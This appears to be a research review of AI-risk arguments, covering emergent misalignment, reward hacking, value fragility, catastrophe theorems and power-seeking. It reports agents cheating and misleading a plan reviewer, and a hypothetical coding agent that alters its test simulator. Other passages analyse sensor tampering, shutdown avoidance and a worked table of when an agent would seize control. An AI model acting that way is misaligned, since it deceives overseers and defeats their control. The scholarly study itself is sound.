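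In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) language models on examples of insecure computer code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as ones about power or society, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that this broad misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers trained models on the same code but presented it as material for a security course. So the effect depended on what the code suggested about whoever was writing it, not just on the code being insecure.

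Later studies found the effect in several families of models and with other training material, such as bad medical advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% across four models and three subjects, while models trained on good examples from the same subjects were rarely misaligned. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), affected models can still refuse plainly harmful requests, so they haven't simply lost their safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear.

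The study of persona subspaces found a pattern of activity, present before the fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all drew on. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had no fine-tuning produced misalignment, which reached 45.4% at higher strengths. Models seem to learn many kinds of character from human writing, including nasty ones, and narrow fine-tuning can bring one out.

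This counts against Thorstad's expectation that broad training will keep misgeneralisation narrow. But it doesn't support the idea of alien goals, since the models behaved like recognisable human villains. The researchers also used harmful examples on purpose, which a careful company wouldn't do.

A company might do something similar by accident, though. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, about cheating that arises in the kind of reinforcement learning companies use for their products. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which misalignment rose clearly when models began to cheat, but not in training runs where they never learned to.

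Inoculation prompting is a surprisingly effective remedy. If the instructions during training present cheating as acceptable, models still learn to cheat, but they end up about as well aligned as models that never learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether a belief could give models the same protection. The researchers trained a model on invented documents in which cheating was compatible with good behaviour. The model came to profess this belief, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but the belief didn't protect it from emergent misalignment. This is some evidence that what a model says about right and wrong can differ from what governs its behaviour.

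According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can also seem to remove emergent misalignment but actually hide it, so that it reappears only in particular contexts.

### Can training remove bad values?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. Teams of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on small open models for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and built on those that scored best. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

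For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method did better on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because only they could learn from their failures. Their result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat.

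In a further test, the agents had to improve a model stronger than themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's released version scored 72%.

These results are good evidence that developers can reduce bad behaviour they know how to measure. Companies have commercial reasons to fix sycophancy and deception even if they never think about the long-run future, so the results also affect what we should expect by default. But the tests measured only behaviour, so a schemer hiding its goals would pass them. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they note that some failures might appear only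 when an agent works for days.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the system reviewing its plans. None of the cheating affected the reported results.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about honest mistakes. Much alignment research has no test that settles whether an answer is right, so people have to judge the answers, and they could miss the same errors that the AI systems miss. Developers might then release a system with bad goals because they believed they had fixed it.

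## How far can an AI system's values differ from ours before the outcome is bad?

Training will probably leave an AI system with values at least slightly different from those its developers wanted. How much this matters depends on how quickly the harm grows with the size of the difference. If small differences do only a little harm, developers just have to get close. The bad-goals premise becomes much easier to defend if almost any difference ruins the outcome, because developers would then have to get human values exactly right.

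### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, imagines a mind with almost all human values but without boredom, by which he means our desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Every moment would be good by our standards, but the future as a whole would be nearly worthless.

He gives two more examples. A mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel as though it had helped a friend without helping anyone. Another mind might value everything we do except experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He concludes that losing any one of several human values would make the future worthless even if all the others survived, although he accepts that this isn't true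 of every value.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system wouldn't necessarily get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. An efficient agent explores until further searching isn't worthwhile, then keeps using the best option it has found. People go on wanting novelty for its own sake, which he considers a quirk of our evolution.

Grace objects that these examples show what happens if you remove a value, not if you get it slightly wrong. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a normal face. But AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. The worst error she had seen from one face generator was a face made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. She suspects that writing values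 down seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now that systems learn from examples.

She also points out that human values cover a range. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI system's values fell within that range, letting it decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other human decide, though this doesn't settle whether the outcome would be good enough. A wider range includes values that differ from ours but that incentives can keep in check, as they do with most evil people. This wider range is probably smaller for very capable systems.

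Showing that developers can't align AI perfectly isn't enough to show that the outcome will be bad. We also need to know how large the error will be and how large an error we can tolerate, and Grace thinks nobody knows how much we can tolerate. She also finds it hard to describe a slight error that would be catastrophic. For example, a system might value satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, but it isn't obvious why that would be a disaster.

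People who accept the argument reply that the face analogy is about imitation. A face generator produces images like the ones it learned from, but there are no examples of superhuman performance for a system to imitate. The obvious alternative is to train a network to score how face-like an image is and then search for the image with the highest score, but with current networks that image isn't a face.

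This reply seems right about systems that search for whatever scores highest on a learned measure of human values. Grace's analogy is more convincing for systems that mostly act as thoughtful people would. Today's language models are a mixture, because developers train them first to imitate human writing and then to score well.

### When small errors do little harm

There is a simple proof that some errors are harmless. Let U be our utility function and A the AI system's, and suppose they differ by at most e in every state. Of the states the system can bring about, let b be the one that we like best and c the one that it likes best. Then:

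U(b) ≤ A(b) + e ≤ A(c) + e ≤ U(c) + 2e

The first and last steps hold because the two functions never differ by more than e, and the middle step holds because c is the option the system rates highest. So we lose at most 2e by letting the system choose. The loss can be more than e because the system might underrate b and overrate c.

For example, suppose we score states from 0 to 100 and the system's scores are never off by more than 3 points. It might rate a state worth 90 at 87 and a state worth 85 at 88, and so choose the worse one. That outcome is 5 points worse than the alternative, and errors of this size could never make the difference more than 6.

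*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a version of this proof for expected utility. The proof requires the two utility functions to share a common scale and the error to be small everywhere. Tests can check only some cases, and the paper warns that an error that looks small in those cases may be much larger for the plans a system finds by optimising.

People who accept the argument for AI risk agree that errors of at most e are harmless, but they expect a different kind of error. They think a system's values could be nearly perfect in situations people understand and completely wrong in a few others. Their main example is a system that tampers with its sensors to make things look good. An invented case is a chemical plant where people judge 1,000 training examples by looking at sensor readings.

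| State of the plant | Training examples | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs normally | 900 | 80 | 80 |
| It runs unusually well | 60 | 90 | 89 |
| It has a small leak, which the sensors show | 40 | 30 | 31 |
| It has a large leak, but the system has altered the sensors to show perfect readings | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The system's average error in training is a tenth of a point. But if it can bring about any of these states, it will choose the last, which is the worst. The 2e bound still holds, but e is now 100, so the bound permits a loss of 200 points on a 100-point scale.

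Grace expects the gap between AI and human values to shrink with more data, but more data of the same kind wouldn't help here. If the fourth state appeared in training, judges who saw only the readings would give it 100 too. Developers would need judges who could find out what really happened, for example by inspecting the plant.

The example also answers Grace's point about the region of human values. People disagree about a lot, but almost nobody would want the fourth state if they knew about the leak. However, the harm occurs only if the system can alter the sensors. If it can't, it will choose the second state, which we like best.

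### How many errors does it take?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves several results about errors of this kind. In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. People give a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to making only one of them turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. A system that agrees about the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1 will cause the crash.

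The same is true however many states there are. If people don't consider any state perfect, one wrong value can make a powerful optimiser choose the worst state. It takes more errors if people consider some states perfect, because the system must also be wrong about all of those. With 1,000 states, 99 of them perfect, a total disaster requires at least 100 errors. For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues can always construct a disastrous value function by adding a spike at the worst state, thin enough that random tests almost never find it.

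These results show that disastrous values can pass a demanding test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce such values. Cross and colleagues say this too, and add that their spike isn't a particularly natural function. Estimating the risk would require knowing which values training tends to produce, and the counting argument faced the same difficulty. The sensor example is more worrying than an arbitrary spike because the judges reward what looks good, which is a reason to expect the error.

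The system might also value everything we value, but in the wrong proportions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, found conditions under which an incomplete objective can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, which supports Yudkowsky's worry about missing values. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, discusses when maximising a simplified measure, such as test scores in place of education, is harmful. Cross and colleagues report that he thought objectives covering everything people care about in a simplified form also deserved study.

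Cross and colleagues take up that suggestion using the example of a restaurant whose AI system cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The system might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals, depending on how it weighs the two.

A made-up example shows how much people might lose from a difference in values. Suppose people value two goods, x and y, at 2x + y, but the system values them at x + 2y. If the amounts of x and y must add up to 10, people would choose 10 of x, worth 20 to them. The system would choose 10 of y, worth only 10 to people, so they would lose half the value. If the limit is instead x² + y² = 100, which makes it easier to have a good amount of both, the system would choose about 4.5 of x and 8.9 of y, and people would lose only a fifth of the value they could have had.

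So valuing things in the wrong proportions can do harm, but how much depends on which combinations are possible. Cross and colleagues reach the same conclusion and find that a total disaster of this kind requires an unusual set of possibilities. This somewhat supports Grace's intuition that overvaluing satisfaction a little wouldn't ruin the future.

### How much would a safe objective have to convey?

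Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about human preferences an objective must contain to be safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them, such as a reward for curing cancer. Training a system to copy what doctors do would not count.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The "contemporary value" is the best we can expect from a system that acts without any information about the world or our preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world much as it was. The "primordial value" is the best we can expect from a very capable system that pursues a goal unrelated to our preferences. They expect such a system to rearrange the world into something of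 almost no value to us. They set a safety threshold between the two values and call performance below it catastrophic.

The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps the grid it has now. But suppose its objective is to reduce the number of outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. These changes greatly increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent couldn't do nearly as much harm, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

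In November, the same researchers criticised a similar definition from an early version of this work. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the earlier definition measured badness by what a supremely competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. It therefore made sense only if such an agent would do great harm, which isn't obvious.

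The new lower benchmark is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with our preferences, whatever causes it. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, filling the world with random blocks would destroy everything people had built. That would be a catastrophe, but a malicious agent could do worse by building the city its designer would hate most, in which every building looks like a giant spider. Random blocks are very unlikely to form that city.

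The theorem from March still uses the primordial value. According to the theorem, if a very capable system performs at or above the safety threshold on average, its objective must contain at least this much information about human preferences:

minimum information = D(t, b) / p

D(t, b) = t × log₂(t / b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) / (1 − b))

Here t is the safety threshold, and b is a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. The attainability, p, is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried.

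D roughly reflects how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome. But that outcome might be impossible, so the objective has to identify alternatives. The formula accounts for this by dividing by p, the chance that each outcome is attainable. If p is one in a million, we would expect to go through about a million safe outcomes before finding an attainable one.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, D is:

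0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits

We can now see how the minimum changes with attainability and with the baseline.

| Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in a thousand | 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4 million bits, or half a megabyte |
| 0.001 | 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes |

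Half a megabyte, about as much text as a novel, is 4 million bits. A person who says which of two answers is better conveys at most one bit, so conveying 4 million bits would take at least 4 million comparisons. A large company could collect that many, but not the 4 trillion needed for 500 gigabytes. Making the baseline a thousand times smaller only about doubles the total. The theorem is therefore alarming only if attainability is extremely low.

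Marklund and colleagues think their coding agent would require a prohibitive amount of information. They treat an outcome as a complete record of the prompts, data and logs the agent will encounter, and suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Since the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives, the total would be millions or billions of terabytes.

This seems too high, because D depends on how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. Suppose a system with an unrelated goal has a one in a billion chance of producing an outcome with the maximum value of 1, and otherwise produces nothing of value. The baseline is then about 0.000016, and D is only about 7 bits. For D to reach a terabyte, the baseline would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. A baseline that low would require extraordinary confidence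 that an unrelated goal would produce nothing good.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about any other. But the values people place on outcomes are related. Someone who hates a blackout on Monday will also hate one on Tuesday, and a system can learn this without seeing every possible blackout.

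Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped into "cells". Every outcome in a cell has the same value, but different cells are still independent. The minimum now depends on the chance that a capable system can bring about some outcome in a given cell. If that chance is close to 1, the minimum in our example falls from 4 million bits to about 4.

They doubt that grouping will help this much, because similar outcomes may tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one in a million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable or all unattainable together, the chance that the cell contains an attainable outcome is still one in a million. If they are independent, that chance is about 63%, and the minimum is only about 6 bits. Real outcomes are presumably somewhere in between, but the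 range from 6 bits to 4 million bits is so wide that we can't learn much from the theorem until someone can estimate where they fall.

The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, where they note that humans evolved to want oxygen on a planet that has it. If attainable outcomes tend to suit us better than unattainable ones, a safe objective may need less information.

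Another assumption is that developers set the objective before the system learns about its environment. If they can update it later, they can wait to see which outcomes are actually possible and judge those, instead of preparing for a million possibilities in advance. The system could also ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues consider this a promising way to avoid catastrophe, but it depends on people noticing mistakes in time and on the system continuing to accept corrections.

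Finally, the theorem is about systems that find the best way to maximise an objective. Companies usually train a system with rewards and then release it without further training. The released system isn't explicitly maximising anything, although it might behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe, so the theorem applies to a released system only if it is strongly goal-directed.

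### Would weaker optimisation be safer?

The chemical plant was safe when its system couldn't alter the sensors. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". They consider a system that seeks a high score but pays a penalty for moving too far from harmless, uninformed behaviour. However little information about human preferences the developers can convey, there is some objective and some strength of optimisation that will produce a better result than the contemporary value. (This requires only that some kinds of uninformed behaviour can turn out better than others.)

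So a system with imperfect values can be safe and useful if its capabilities are limited by the right amount. But the theorem doesn't specify that amount or how useful the system would be. With very little information, the improvement might be tiny.

Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways. They often penalise a language model for moving too far from the model that first learned to imitate human writing, or stop its training early. Cross and colleagues recommend considering "quantilizers", which choose at random from their highest-rated actions instead of always taking the top one. Suppose a quantilizer has 1,000 plans and chooses from the top 100, one of which involves tampering with the sensors. It has a 1% chance of tampering, whereas a maximiser that rated that plan highest would certainly do it. But if the quantilizer chose again each day, it would have a 63% chance of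 tampering at least once in 100 days.

A quantilizer also gives up some performance, because it usually doesn't choose the plan it rates highest. A company whose system had never caused trouble might be tempted to let it choose from only the top ten plans, and then from only the top two.

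## Would AI systems with most goals seek power over people?

An AI system can have a goal that nobody wanted and still be harmless. If a system wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, people could leave it to count. To show that goals different from ours would be dangerous, the argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means. If power over people is one of those means, nearly any wrong goal that training produces would bring the system into conflict with us.

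### Three claims in one thesis

Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines two claims. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" in many different situations, for agents with many different aims. He then infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. He lists five of them: survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers, including Carlsmith, added power, which covers most of the others.

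Thorstad separates the two claims and adds a third, which he thinks the argument for AI risk needs:

- **Power would be useful.** Having it would help an agent achieve almost any final goal.
- **Agents would pursue power.** Agents with a wide range of final goals would actually try to get it.
- **Agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.** They would seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad calls this "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit".

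Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one. He values the wealth less than the time it would take, and he would probably fail anyway. Thorstad could also use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek total control over humanity, partly because they wouldn't succeed and partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing.

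An AI system might lack such scruples. The bad-goals premise concerns whether training would leave it without them, and people disagree about that. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power whatever they value.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As Thorstad presents it, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It discounts later rewards by a factor g per step. Its power in a state s is how well it can expect to do from there onwards if it always makes the best choice:

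power(s) = ((1 − g) / g) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward, and the fraction turns that total into an average per step. Since we don't know what the agent values, we average over the reward functions it might have.

Suppose the agent has three moves. It can shut down permanently. It can enter a room on the left that has two places, but it can stay in only one of them and must leave the other as soon as it arrives. Or it can enter a room on the right that has two places, and stay in either. Once it enters a room, it can't leave that room.

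Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent is extremely patient.

| Move | What the agent can do next | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Enter the left room | Stay in one place, or alternate between two | 0.58 |
| Enter the right room | Stay in whichever of two places is better | 0.67 |

Shutting down gives the agent one random reward, which averages 1/2, while the right room gives it the better of two, which averages 2/3.

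Turner and colleagues avoided assuming that rewards are spread evenly like this by taking any set of rewards and reassigning them among the states. In Thorstad's example, an agent values shutdown at 3, each place in the left room at 2 and each place in the right room at 1, so it shuts down. If shutdown swaps values with a place in either room, the agent goes to that room instead.

Suppose that, once we relabel the places an agent visits, it can do everything from state A that it can do from state B, and perhaps more. The theorem is that A gives the agent more power than B under at least as many reorderings of the rewards as it gives less. A companion theorem gives a similar result for which move is best. Shutdown has only one possible future, so under most reorderings something else is better. If a patient agent could stay forever in any of 1,000 places, including shutdown, and no two have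 the same reward, then shutdown is the best choice in only one reordering in 1,000.

Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally stop people from shutting them down if they could. They also conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

### Is the theorem about dangerous agents?

Thorstad accepts the proof but gives three reasons to doubt that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. This matters if a system is already trying to disempower humanity, because people might hope to switch it off, but it doesn't explain why the system would try to disempower humanity. Second, "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity will seek power in that sense too. Third, the claim about accumulating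 resources is only a conjecture. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

His next objection is that the problem would be too easy to fix. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, like counting sheep, and which it can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is the agent's best choice under most reorderings. In the example with 1,000 places, replacing shutdown with 9,000 sheep-counting states would raise the share of reorderings with a harmless best choice from 0.1% to 90%.

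This should not reassure anyone. A sensible agent would consider one way of counting sheep about as good as another, and would value Dreamland about as much as shutdown. If so, we can predict little about an agent's behaviour from the number of states, and we can't conclude that it will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state. This seems right to me about the counting, because we can represent the same situation with one shutdown state or thousands, and the agent's behaviour shouldn't depend on which we choose.

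Thorstad's last objection is that reordering an agent's values doesn't show what a trained agent is likely to value. He imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if those values were swapped, but it isn't just luck that they aren't. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, helping her comes out best in only a quarter of the reorderings instead of half, but he is no more likely to hurt her. The counting argument for scheming has the same weakness, because the number of possible goals doesn't determine how likely training is to produce them.

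This objection narrows the theorem's role. The theorem describes what to expect of an agent if we know nothing about which states it values, and developers who train a system to accept shutdown know more than that. But the theorem is still informative for someone who already believes that training gives developers very little control over a system's goals. An agent that values something else more than being shut down will try to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people.

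### What if an AI system's desires were random?

As a substantial concession to Bostrom, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligent agent called Sia and should treat them as drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks what Sia would probably do.

In the model, Sia assigns a number to each complete way the world could turn out. We don't expect Sia to like any of these worlds more than any other. Each number is as likely to be a given amount above average as the same amount below it. Knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes any other.

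Given any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. The options could be acquiring vast resources and dancing the Macarena. With more options, or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** If the numbers follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose an option whose results are predictable. An unpredictable option averages over many worlds, so it tends to come out as neither the best nor the worst. In Gallow's illustration, the chances of choosing three options are 38%, 33% and 29%, from the most predictable to the least.
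- **Keeping its desires.** In many simple decisions, Sia is more likely to preserve its desires than to change them.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and there are ten prizes in all. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia has a 90% chance of waiting.

He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. Cognitive enhancement might even leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what it would decide afterwards.

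Gallow shows that the bias towards more choices can lead Sia to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and then face the same choice again if it survives. If the game has at most ten rounds, Sia has eleven possible plans, because it can take the safe option in any one of the ten rounds or play roulette in all ten. Ten of these plans begin with roulette, so if Sia commits to a plan at the start and is equally likely to choose any of them, it will probably play roulette in the first round.

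The biases also don't make any particular action likely. Gallow compares them to our preference for round numbers. Someone naming a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either. He proves that in a one-off decision with three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50% chance. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

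Much of this depends on the assumption that Sia can care about how it gets a result as well as what the result is. Suppose Sia can accept an apple now, or go to a shop and choose between an apple and a pear. If Sia cares only about which fruit it gets, going to the shop can't be worse. But Gallow's model treats an apple now and an apple from the shop as different worlds with unrelated values, so there is a one in three chance that Sia prefers to take the apple now.

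In Gallow's model, the route to a result matters to a system as much as the result. Gallow's reason is that a system that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to stop in order to repurpose humanity's atoms. But giving the two equal weight is an odd assumption about a system that people built to get results. The closer a system comes to caring only about outcomes, the more useful extra options become to it.

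Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, raise a different objection, which is that most of Gallow's paper is about one-off decisions, whereas they expect dangerous power-seeking to involve a series of them. They don't think his short discussion of such series contradicts instrumental convergence. That discussion finds a bias towards keeping options open, although Gallow is right that this isn't the same as a bias towards ruling people.

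### When does power predict what an agent will do?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) tries to defend what is true in the thesis. He considers agents that care only about final outcomes and models their situation as a decision tree. Some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and every path ends in an outcome. Each plan gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

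Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility. The process that sets its utilities favours no outcome in advance and allows any pattern of utilities, though the agent will almost certainly care about something. Tarsney proves results for four ways of defining when one position is more powerful than another.

| The more powerful position | A random agent with a choice of the two |
|---|---|
| Offers every lottery the other does, and more | Is more likely to choose it |
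| Extends the other's range in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| Would offer everything the other does, and more, if we relabelled the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| Would extend the other's range in every direction if we relabelled the outcomes | Is more likely to choose it |

The results in the top two rows are simple, but they cover some of Bostrom's examples. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so it is left with a single lottery. If it survives, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information can't hurt the agent, since it can ignore it. If a position extends an agent's range in every direction, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

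Most real choices aren't like this, because each option makes some things possible and rules out others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent is more likely to do in every case. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the others with a 50% chance each. Position B lets it raise one outcome to 60%, leaving the others with 20% each. We can compare the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get:

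| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and two are worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the power to avoid the worst outcome, so it chooses A. The hard-to-please agent wants the power to make the best outcome more likely, so it chooses B. We can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

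This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can get close to absolute power, by which Tarsney means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing can be better than that for an agent that cares only about outcomes, whichever outcomes it prefers. So the thesis is much more predictive if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If they instead exist alongside many other powerful agents, as people do now, seeking power will often be risky and will close off other options, and the thesis may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

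Tarsney also doesn't claim that gaining power means taking it from someone else. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody has lost any. One agent's power comes at another's expense when they want different things and won't give way. That seems likely between people and a badly misaligned system, but it is an extra assumption. An AI system might also dislike seeking power. Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about a system, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so such preferences may not undermine the weaker forms of convergence.

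His result makes the argument depend much more on the control premise, because whether a system has reason to try to take control depends partly on whether it could succeed.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely. To judge whether it does, Sharadin argues, we have to compare the action with a particular alternative.

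He illustrates why this matters with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, eating people would serve him better than eating poison, so he has a reason to eat people rather than poison. This should worry us only if we expect these to be his only options for dinner.

Similarly, acquiring extreme amounts of resources would serve almost any goal better than acquiring none. But an AI system will rarely have to choose between the two. Sharadin suggests we could make sure of this by giving every agent, including AI systems, a basic income. The relevant comparison is between extreme and moderate amounts, and for many goals the extreme amount is no better. If you want to buy a stick of gum, a dollar is as good as a million dollars. If you want to belong to the middle class, a vast fortune would prevent it.

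Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal more closely. If the goal is to count all the sand on a beach, having counted 99% of it is a better fit than having counted 50%. But owning more resources doesn't in itself bring the world closer to a finished count. It might make a finished count more likely, but that argument again relies on comparing probabilities.

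Bostrom argues that even an easily satisfied goal doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. Suppose a system's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and go on acquiring resources for further checks indefinitely.

However, Bostrom says this would happen only if acquiring resources had no relevant drawback for the agent. Even a small drawback is enough to prevent endless checking. Suppose the first count has a 1% chance of being wrong, and each recount makes that chance ten times smaller. The first recount raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points and the second by only 0.09. If the system's goals treat each recount as being as bad as losing 0.1 percentage points, it will recount once and stop. Companies pay for the computers their systems use, so they have an ordinary commercial reason to train systems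 to stop.

### What would taking over cost?

Grace makes a related objection. She accepts that controlling the world would help with most goals, even finding romance, if it took no effort. But taking over the world is so hard that it would be an absurd first step towards almost anything people want. It would presumably be easier for an advanced AI system, but the fact that power is useful doesn't show that it would be easy enough to go from an absurd plan to the best one.

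Gallow's example is an AI system that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to invent new technology or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. Sharadin makes the same point about ambitious goals. He would happily have millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme amounts of resources is harder than pursuing moderate amounts, and some of the ways it can fail are worse.

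An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the AI system's goal. Suppose an agent rates outcomes from 0 to 1. Taking control would be worth 0.99 to it, and a failed attempt would be worth 0 because people would shut it down. It should try to take control if its chance of success multiplied by 0.99 is greater than the value it expects from cooperating.

| What the agent expects from cooperating | Chance of success needed |
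|---|---|
| 0.95 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 1% |

An agent that is already doing well by its own standards would try to seize power only if it were nearly certain to succeed. One that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips, and gets almost nothing it wants from cooperating with us, would try even with a 2% chance of success. So we can reduce the danger by giving AI systems more of what they want, as Sharadin's basic income would, but this works better on systems that are easy to satisfy.

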